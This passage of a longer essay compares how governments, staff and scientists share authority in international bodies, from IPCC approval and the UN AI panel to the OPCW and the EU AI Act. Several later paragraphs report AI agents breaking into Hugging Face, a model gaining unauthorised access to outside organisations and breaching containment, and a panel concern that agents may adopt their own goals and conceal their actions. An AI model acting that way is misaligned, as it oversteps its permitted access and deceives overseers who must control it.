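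1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom governments elect, chooses among the nominees.
2. The authors write the chapters and revise them after outside experts and governments have commented.
3. The authors draft the summary, and governments send written comments on it.
4. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary sentence by sentence. Small groups work on disputed passages. The delegates decide by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence.
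5. The authors compare each proposed change with the chapters and can refuse one that contradicts them.
6. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole. After that, apart from minor edits, the authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

The authors' right to refuse protects them better against false additions than against deletions, because a summary that leaves something out does not contradict the chapters. Suppose a panel on AI reported that Norland's chips had run at about 40 percent of full speed. Norland's delegate could not get the figure in the summary changed to 30 percent, but she could withhold her approval until the sentence was removed.

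Something similar happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved a summary on ways to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates agreed to the section on that subject only after the authors removed everything that made any government uncomfortable. This was almost three-quarters of the text. Many of the delegates were also climate negotiators, and Stavins thought they were protecting their positions in the coming treaty talks. Governments also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full chapter and the charts remained in the longer report, where far fewer people would see them.

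Berlin was an exception. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with final texts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in recent reports. Summaries shrank on politically sensitive subjects where delegates could not agree. An AI agency should expect similar disagreements and cuts, since a summary about a named company or country would nearly always be sensitive.

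### Does approval bind governments?

The main argument for having governments approve reports is that they find it hard to disown a text they have agreed to. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, writes that approval makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the content. If a minister later calls a finding alarmist, someone will probably point out that her own delegation approved it.

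The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming shows how far approval binds governments. Delegates adopted its summary after a week of disputes over issues including equity and how to describe gaps in knowledge (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*). The United States did not block the summary but refused to endorse the findings. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report, while the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait were willing only to "note" it. All four belong to the IPCC and could have objected to the summary in October. Approval may have made it awkward for them to call particular sentences false, but it did not commit them to acting on the report or even to welcoming it.

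The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise for an AI panel. An advisory council could amend the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, and would approve the final version by consensus if possible or by two-thirds if not. No single government could delete a passage, as it can under consensus. But outvoted governments would have little reason to feel bound by the report. Two-thirds of a council can also be wrong about the science, so the panel's scientists would still need the right to refuse changes that contradict their evidence.

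### The UN panel on AI

The United Nations chose not to give governments the power to approve its AI panel's reports. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so that they could give it some guidance. He says richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

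The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate told the Assembly her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that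 authoritarian regimes might influence.

The authority she objected to is small. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The panel presents its annual report there, but the resolution has no provision for governments to approve, accept or even note it. The Dialogue's co-chairs, whom the Assembly's president appoints, write a separate summary of the discussion.

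The panel also controls its own text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes in its preliminary report that members had full discretion over the content and broadly agree on it, though none has to endorse every point. A UN secretariat helps with logistics but has no say over the findings. Governments keep other forms of control, because they appoint the members, provide much of the funding through voluntary contributions, and can decide in 2027 whether the panel continues on its present terms.

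A panel that is independent of governments may still not be independent of companies. Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but leaves the panel to write most of its own working rules. An IPCC-style plenary of governments would have written those rules for it.

Without an approval session, the panel has worked quickly. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. In September it released a brief on how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists another of the panel's briefs, published by 20 November, on how countries can build AI capacity.

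The September brief is the best example so far of what experts may write when governments cannot edit their work. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It adds a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The cybersecurity statement comes close to blaming an American company. If governments had needed to approve the brief line by line, the United States could have insisted on removing that statement, and the brief would probably not have appeared within about two months of the incident. But no government has agreed to any of the brief, and the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, can ignore it. Oweke adds that such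 briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

A second body of experts gives governments a little more influence. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to each of its first two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The writers decide what to do with the comments, and the report does not need governments' approval.

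Government advisers can correct errors and warn the writers about sensitive passages, but cannot insist on deletions. Their review probably does more to help governments understand the report than to commit them to it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report draws on the Safety Report, so agreement between the two should count as less than two independent opinions.

### Committees of government experts

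A delegate can also be an expert. Many organizations have specialized committees in which civil servants with technical training represent their governments and prepare decisions for the main political body. Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy* that such committees can lead an organization to decisions its members would not have reached by bargaining alone, even if the secretariat is tiny and every committee member faithfully represents a government.

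They argue that because the committee's task is narrow, governments cannot trade concessions across many subjects there and do better by sending people who understand the one subject. These experts share professional standards and find it hard to defend a proposal their colleagues can see is technically wrong, so they tend to agree on something technically sound that most governments can accept. The ministers or ambassadors above them then receive a finished proposal, and reopening it would be slow and might produce nothing better. A government that still objects has to argue against a conclusion its own expert accepted.

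Giesen and colleagues looked for these conditions in 20 organizations with small secretariats or none, ten in financial regulation and ten in environmental protection. Together they had over 170 committees. More than half of the committees dealt only with scientific or technical matters, and more than two-thirds consisted of expert officials from member governments. Only about a tenth consisted of independent experts, and about a tenth could take final decisions. These figures are evidence that the conditions are common, but not that committees change decisions.

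Giesen and colleagues rely on one case for that. OSPAR, through which 15 European states and the EU protect the north-east Atlantic, wanted to create a reserve for seabirds covering about 600,000 square kilometres. Denmark, Iceland and Norway wanted to leave out the seabed, which they might want to exploit. A committee of marine experts from all the members, including those three, had agreed on a scientific document that described the seabed and the water above it as one ecosystem. In 2021 ministers protected only the water, as one would expect when any member can block a decision. But they also declared they intended to add the seabed, and they did so in 2023 after another scientific review.

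The sequence fits the theory, though Giesen and colleagues chose the case because it was typical of what they expected. Diplomatic pressure or changing economic interests could also have changed the three governments' positions between 2021 and 2023. The case shows that members of a government's delegation can disagree with each other, which is left out when the process is described as a simple contest between staff and states.

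An AI agency could put such a committee between its inspectors and its council, with members from national AI institutes who can read a training log. If Norland's own expert agreed that the two 30-day runs were a single run, Norland's ambassador would have trouble persuading the council otherwise. Norland could send a loyal diplomat instead of an expert, but the diplomat would struggle to win technical arguments. The UN panel only gives advice, and Giesen and colleagues expect such panels to have less influence because they do not put a proposal before the body that decides.

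### Can scientists decide that a model is dangerous?

Separating a scientific panel from a political forum assumes that someone can tell science from policy. The 1992 UN climate treaty commits states to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. The IPCC has declined to say what level of warming is dangerous, on the ground that this involves a value judgment. Governments chose a limit of 2°C in 2010 and tightened it in 2015.

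For AI, companies mostly draw this line. The UN panel found that leading developers hold back models that exceed risk thresholds they have defined themselves, without standardized evaluation or outside verification. Suppose a panel checks one such judgment by giving 200 people with no training in biology a laboratory task relevant to making a pathogen. Of the 100 who use the model, 12 succeed, compared with 6 of the 100 who don't.

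The model appears to have doubled the success rate, but with so few successes the difference could be luck. The effect is not statistically significant by the usual research standard, which allows a false alarm one time in 20. But someone who had no opinion beforehand should now think it about 93 percent likely that the model helps. A report could accurately say either "no significant effect" or "very probably helps", and the two phrases would affect a council very differently.

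The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments here, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, instead of declaring it true or false, and let others decide. Jeffrey's answer works well for part of the problem. Suppose governments define "dangerous" as raising the success rate by at least ten percentage points. On the same data, the chance that the model does so is about 16 percent. If a missed dangerous model costs $100 million and a needless delay costs $2 million, as in the earlier example of 200 models, a government should hold the model back whenever that chance exceeds about 2 percent. A government that puts the cost of delay at $50 million should hold it back only if the chance exceeds about 33 percent. At 16 percent,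 the first government should hold the model back and the second should release it, even though they agree on the facts.

But the 16 percent already depends on choices the panel made. If governments had set the bar at five points, the figure would have been about 60 percent. The result of any model test also depends on its design, for example on whether the company's safeguards were switched on. Even a definition can be contested. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel, apparently trying to be neutral, takes a political position by defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it.

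Scientists studying AI also depend on companies far more than climate scientists do. Kerry (2024) notes in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* that the IPCC can draw on a vast record of weather observations, while only a small group of experts knows most of the data about AI. If nobody else has run the trial described above, a panel allowed only to review existing research cannot run it themselves.

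A treaty could still divide the work reasonably well between states and experts. Before any case arose, states would decide how large an effect counts as dangerous and what probability is high enough to act on. Experts would design the test, publish its conditions and report the probability of such an effect. Governments could comment on the design but not on the result. A government that disliked the result could ask for a second test, but it could not redefine "dangerous" to suit the model in question.

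## How states control a secretariat, and whether independence improves its work

A government that cannot change a finding can still influence the staff who write it. It can help choose their director-general, cut their budget or refuse to renew their mandate. States set some controls before the staff act, such as the wording of the mandate and the length of contracts, and apply others afterwards, such as dismissing a director-general or withholding money.

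Controls set in advance are easier to accept because nobody yet knows which government the staff will accuse. A control applied afterwards usually follows a particular decision, so staff may see it as punishment and write the next report more cautiously. The delegation model also supports setting limits in advance.

### The tools and what they cost

States can shape an agency for years, at little expense, by choosing its director-general. The president of the World Bank has always been an American and the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) always a European, according to *Informal state influence in international organizations* (Zaccaria and Reinsberg, 2025). The paper adds that such heads often take powerful posts at home afterwards, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with their governments. This influence reduces trust, because other members will discount findings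 from someone they regard as a rival's candidate. Appointments also need agreement, so a single state can sometimes keep posts empty, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals judges.

States can influence a director-general who wants a second term because they control reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that source of influence, but it would also keep a poorly chosen director-general in office longer.

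Money gives individual governments more control than votes do. Members pay a fixed fee, and many also make voluntary contributions, which they can earmark for a particular project or country. Zaccaria and Reinsberg examined more than 110,000 activities of 49 organizations from 1990 to 2020. When one of their own nationals was in charge, donors gave more in total, in smaller individual contributions, but attached tighter conditions. Zaccaria and Reinsberg had expected fewer conditions. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether donors got what they wanted. Earlier research cited in the study found that earmarked money lowers performance compared with general funding, perhaps because staff spend so much time accounting for it. The problem would be worse in an inspectorate, because a government that could earmark money for inspections in Norland would in effect be choosing whom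 to inspect.

Governments can also lend their own officials to a secretariat. For an AI agency, this may be the quickest way to get people who can read a training log. But as Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, governments expect these officials to put national interests first. In the 1990s, critics accused a senior American official in the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq of helping the CIA use it to spy. Such an accusation, even if false, gives a suspected state an excuse to keep inspectors out.

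*Controlling International Organisations*, by da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht, divides reporting duties into "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In a police patrol, states check the staff's work regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong. With a fire alarm, they wait for a company, a charity or another government to complain. Patrols take up staff time, while alarms favour whoever has the means to complain loudly. Reports to members can also warn the wrong people, since Norland's delegate would see any inspection plans that staff had to show the council.

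An expiry date forces states to review a mandate, but also lets a minority end the mandate by blocking renewal, as Russia did with the joint investigation in Syria. Staff who know when the vote is coming may be tempted to delay an awkward finding until after it.

Withdrawal is the most drastic way for a state to control a secretariat. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, after Palestine joined in 2011, and later left. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its regular budget and the United States lost its vote, but Palestine remained a member. A state under suspicion can also leave to avoid scrutiny. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 during the dispute over its plutonium. An AI treaty could require a long notice period before withdrawal, with inspections continuing until it ends.

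### The removal of José Bustani

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the OPCW's members appoint a director-general but does not mention dismissing one. In April 2002 the members nevertheless dismissed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had led the organization since May 1997. They had reappointed him by acclamation in 2000, a year early, for a second four-year term ending on 12 May 2005.

On 28 February 2002 the American representative told Bustani of Washington's complaints and asked him to resign. The United States accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani rejected the charges and has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for an invasion. American officials insisted that the reason was his management.

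On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion needed 28 votes but got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special session of the plenary, which voted on 22 April to dismiss him immediately, by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. As in the plenary's 2018 vote on Syria, abstentions did not count. If they had, the motion would have failed with 49 percent support.

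Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organizations. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal records the OPCW's argument that it had no jurisdiction because Bustani was not a staff member and the decision was political. The judges replied that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons for it are political.

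The judges found that the special session had been properly called. But the session gave no reason for dismissing Bustani beyond a "lack of confidence", and he had not had a hearing before an independent body. The judges held that if states could dismiss a director-general at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair procedure. Bustani had also alleged that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges did not rule on that because they had already found the dismissal unlawful.

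They set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term, €50,000 for moral injury, and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries.

The fixed term therefore protected Bustani's income but not his job. The ruling came almost 15 months after the dismissal, when a successor was in office, and he did not ask to return. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so the seven governments that had voted to keep him shared the cost. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, observes that the decision can be read as a new step towards courts reviewing political bodies, but that a director-general is also an employee. The judges could review the dismissal because Bustani had an employment contract. If members had instead cut the secretariat's budget until he resigned, he would probably have had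 no case.

An AI treaty could list the grounds for dismissal, require a hearing before an independent panel, and keep the director-general in office until the panel reports. It could also require two-thirds of all members to vote for dismissal, a threshold the motion against Bustani would not have met.

### Checks that need no vote

Dismissing a director-general is a crude way to deal with a doubtful finding. Other checks test the finding itself, and a government can use them without winning a vote.

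Publishing the reasons lets outsiders look for mistakes. If the agency explains how it got from Norland's power records to a utilization rate of 40 percent, any competent engineer can check the calculation. Some evidence will be a trade secret or come from intelligence, so reviewers may have to see it in confidence.

Recording staff dissents might have helped in the Douma case, but governments can then see whom to pressure. As a compromise, the WTO lets individual panelists include anonymous separate opinions in a report.

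The OPCW sends samples from disputed inspections to at least two outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a banned chemical in 5 percent of clean samples and misses it in 5 percent of contaminated ones. If their errors are independent and the agency acts only when both find the chemical, it makes false accusations over 0.25 percent of clean samples but misses almost 10 percent of contaminated ones. The second laboratory adds little if both use the same flawed method. An AI agency could give the same training logs to two teams that use different methods, and publish both estimates when they disagree.

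Internal oversight examines how the whole organization works. Lall (2023) argues in *Making International Institutions Work* that evaluation offices, rights of access to documents and complaints procedures can improve an organization's work without giving governments more control over its policies. An evaluation office is less effective if it answers to the director-general it evaluates. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit avoids this problem because it is separate from the 28 UN organizations it reviews, which include the IAEA.

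Tribunals protect staff from their own director-general as well as from states. According to Kanth (2026) in *Trade*, the ILO Administrative Tribunal ordered the WTO in February 2026 to compensate two former deputy directors-general. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had ended their contracts soon after taking office in March 2021. The award came almost five years later and amounted to three months' salary. An inspector who fears dismissal over an unwelcome estimate would need a much quicker remedy.

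### Do independent agencies do better work?

Lall argues that states are a greater danger than the runaway bureaucracies critics often see in international organizations. The states that found an organization all gain from promising to pursue common goals, but once it is running, each can gain by bending it towards its own interests. If Lall is right, organizations that can resist this should perform better.

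To test the idea, Lall gathered ratings of 54 organizations from 2008 to 2018, for a total of 293 observations, each of one organization in one year. The ratings came from the aid agencies of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and from a network of 18 donor countries. These evaluators used 51 indicators of results, financial management, strategy and use of knowledge, and Lall combined each evaluator's indicators into a single score. The evaluators drew on documents, site visits and the opinions of governments, charities and businesses, though some consulted much more widely than others.

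Lall measured autonomy twice, on a scale from 0 to 6. To measure it in practice, Lall used senior officials' answers to questions about whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and whether that body decides by majority or needs unanimity. Officials in all 54 organizations answered. This measure also included the shares of income from private donors and from the organization's own earnings. To measure autonomy on paper, Lall looked for the same features in the founding treaties and formal rules. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

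Only autonomy in practice was associated with better performance. An increase of one standard deviation in practical autonomy, a typical difference between organizations, was associated with a rise from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in autonomy on paper was associated with a rise only to the 52nd. These estimates control for the number of members, how much their foreign policies differ and how many policy areas the organization covers.

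Causation may run the other way, because states leave successful agencies alone. Lall accepts that this happens and tries to separate the two effects. The first step is to predict each organization's autonomy from other characteristics, such as its partnerships with charities and businesses and whether it does work that states find hard to monitor. Lall then tests whether predicted autonomy goes with better performance. Since the prediction does not use the performance ratings, success should not inflate it. The link is stronger under this method, and the same increase in autonomy goes with a rise to the 86th percentile in performance.

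The reply works only if those characteristics affect performance solely through autonomy, which is doubtful. Partnerships with charities may simply help an organization deliver more vaccines. Lall repeated the analysis without partnerships and the results still fitted the argument, but running field operations could also affect ratings directly. Lall also concludes that autonomy affects performance more strongly than performance affects autonomy. The effect of autonomy on performance is more consistent across the tests, but the reverse effect is not small. On average, a typical improvement in performance went with a rise in autonomy from the median to the 95th percentile.

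There is good evidence that organizations whose staff have more freedom in practice get better ratings, and that written rules are a poor guide to how much freedom staff have. It is less certain that giving staff more freedom would improve a particular agency. The ratings also do not measure capture by states, so Lall relies on case studies of seven food and health organizations to examine it. All the evaluators were donors, who might favour organizations they control. Lall points out that this bias would work against the finding, since it would raise the ratings of less autonomous organizations.

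Lall's sample of 54 organizations includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, which is its biggest gap for an AI inspectorate. Most of the organizations provide aid or finance, and few have to accuse the governments that fund them. Lall also finds that organizations with partners outside government tend to have more autonomy, but such partnerships may not suit an AI agency, because its most useful partners would be the companies it inspects.

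Heldt and colleagues looked for agency slack in 16 UN organizations. Slack is hard to observe, so they inferred it when states responded by hiring an outside evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff. They studied one organization at two dates and found slack in 11 of the 17 cases. The IAEA was not among the 11.

Nine of the 11 fitted one of two patterns. In both, the secretariat rather than member states controlled hiring. In one pattern, outside groups also had wide access to the organization. In the other, the mandate was vague and the leadership had delegated much of its authority to lower levels. But secretariat control of hiring did not always lead to slack. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) secretariat also controlled hiring, but short contracts and a narrow mandate seem to have limited what its staff could do. At the UN Office on Drugs and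 Crime, donors controlled many posts through earmarked money, but there was still slack.

The weakness of this measure is that states also punish agencies for doing their job. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that budgets can shrink for other reasons. They cite the American cut to UNESCO's funding as a response to slack by its secretariat, but the United States made the cut because member states had voted to admit Palestine.

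Eight organizations appear in both studies. The six in which Heldt and colleagues found slack all rank 43rd or lower out of 54 in Lall's average ratings. They found none in the other two, the World Food Programme, which ranks 11th, and the FAO, which ranks 44th. States may have interfered because an organization was performing poorly, or their interference may have caused the poor performance. Eight cases are too few to tell which, but they suggest that cutting budgets and adding committees does not reliably improve an organization's work.

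*Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, by Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, helps explain why formal rules predict so little. They scored the formal autonomy of nine secretariats on eight indicators, including job security, research capacity and sources of income. They also used interviews with 124 people to judge whether staff push their own ideas or wait for instructions. Formal autonomy and staff initiative were only loosely connected. The UN refugee agency has little formal autonomy and depends on about 20 donor countries, but its officials said they were willing to clash with those donors. The International Labour Organization's staff have much more formal autonomy, but one staff member said "we do as told". The IMF's staff had both autonomy and initiative.

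These findings rest on officials' descriptions of themselves in a small sample of nine secretariats. Bauer and colleagues conclude that formal oversight may work only if states also hold staff to account informally. The same evidence should concern states that want a strong AI agency, because staff with full legal power to open an inquiry into Norland may still wait for a government to ask.

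## How the European Union divides powers over general-purpose AI

In the European Union, staff, states and scientists already share authority over advanced AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The member states wrote these rules, but their representatives have no vote on whether a particular model is dangerous, whether its developer broke the law or how large the fine should be.

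### The Office, the Board and the panel

The AI Office does the daily work, but it is not a separate legal entity. Under Article 64 of the Act, the European Commission develops its expertise in AI through the Office. The Act defines every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*). Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Officials in the Office therefore investigate and draft decisions, and the Commission is legally responsible for them.

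The Commission has a large permanent staff, but 27 commissioners lead it, one from each member state. Governments nominate the commissioners, most of whom are career politicians, but they may not take instructions from any government once in office. The Commission is therefore neither a secretariat nor a council in the sense used for the IAEA.

Under Articles 65 and 66, the AI Board has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, the Board reviewed recent AI incidents, compared national experiences and endorsed new rules for electing its chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Article 67 adds an advisory forum for companies, researchers and civil society.

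Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission set the panel's rules in an implementing regulation in March 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and most members work at universities. Yoshua Bengio is a member, so the panel overlaps with the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report.

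### One model's path through the Act

Suppose the company in Norland, which is outside the EU, wants to sell its model in the EU. Its training used about 0.86 × 10^26 FLOP according to the corrected meter readings, which is just below the limit in Norland's treaty but more than eight times the EU's threshold. *Article 51* creates a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class. The threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for training, so the company could not get below it by describing its training as two runs.

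The company has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. At 33 percent utilization, Norland's 50,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven days. Anyone planning a 60-day run on them would know this in advance, so the Commission should hear about the model long before training ends.

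With its notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model stays in the class. The burden of proof is therefore on the company. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The company might also distil a smaller model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. No presumption applies, but the Commission can still designate the smaller model as a systemic risk. Because the model is below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission, which must justify the designation using criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

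The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to RGPD's *Article 90*. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. No government or company can block an alert. But the Commission only "may" act on it, after informing the Board, and the panel cannot open an inquiry itself.

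The Commission usually begins an inquiry by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It can demand access to the model through the company's programming interface, or to the source code, and appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain about its developer.

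Article 93 then lets the Commission require the company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the company procedural rights, including a hearing in most cases. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving false information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

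Finally, the company can challenge the Commission's decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul other decisions that are unlawful, but they do not usually replace the Commission's technical judgment with their own. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it.

The Commission decides at every step before the case reaches court. The table shows what the member states and the panel can do.

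| Step | Member states | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute threshold | Ministers can object | Can advise |
| Designating a smaller model | No vote | Can send a qualified alert |
| Requesting information | No vote | Can ask the Commission to make a request |
| Evaluating the model | The Board gives its view first | Members can serve as evaluators |
| Ordering a withdrawal or other measure | No vote | No formal role |
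| Imposing a fine | No vote | No formal role |

### How the threshold changes

A compute threshold goes out of date quickly, and amending an EU law can take years. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts on its own under powers legislators have given it. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, but they do not vote.

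The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more months. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority of ministers. Absences and abstentions therefore help the Commission, as they do under the EU's rule on deficit fines.

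Parliament and ministers can reject the new threshold but cannot amend it. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, governments that would have preferred 2 × 10^24 will probably accept it, because the only alternative is to keep 10^25. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power altogether, which is a cruder form of control. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

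The Act sets no numerical limits on how far the Commission may move the threshold, and it is not obvious which way the Commission should move it. Article 51 says the threshold should "reflect the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But the most advanced models also keep improving, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may fall well behind them even if it is more dangerous than the models the drafters had in mind. The Commission could then use the definition to justify raising the threshold. An AI treaty would give the agency's staff clearer guidance if it defined danger by what a model can do rather than by its rank among other models.

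Member states have more control over implementing acts, in which the Commission fills in the details of how to apply a law. Before adopting one under the AI Act, the Commission must submit a draft to a committee of national officials. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission cannot adopt it but can revise it or go to an appeal committee. If neither side has a qualified majority, the Commission may usually adopt the draft, but not if a simple majority opposes it or if it concerns certain subjects, including the protection of human health and safety.

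The Commission used this procedure for the scientific panel's rules, and the Act also requires it for the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Governments therefore vote beforehand on how the Commission will run an evaluation, but can only object afterwards to changes in the threshold used to decide which models face the strictest rules. This makes some sense because the threshold needs frequent changes, while procedures should stay stable and affect how national authorities work. But lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP could matter far more to companies than most procedural details.

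### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

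The Office soon had a harder case. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations without permission. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The companies volunteered some documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' reporting.

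The scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account, published on 25 November, does not mention a qualified alert. The panel influenced the inquiry without one because the Office wanted its help. An alert would matter more if the experts saw a danger that the Office preferred not to pursue, but the panel is too new for anyone to know how such a disagreement would end.

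It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the rules cover models that escape from testing. The Commission can argue that they do, because Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Court of Justice has not settled the question. An AI treaty should state plainly that it covers models still being tested, since the most capable models may spend months inside a company before anyone else uses them.

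In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November, civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers published an open letter asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check compute use and test results. Less than four months is a short time for a major investigation, so the lack of an announced fine is weak evidence of how the Commission will use its powers.

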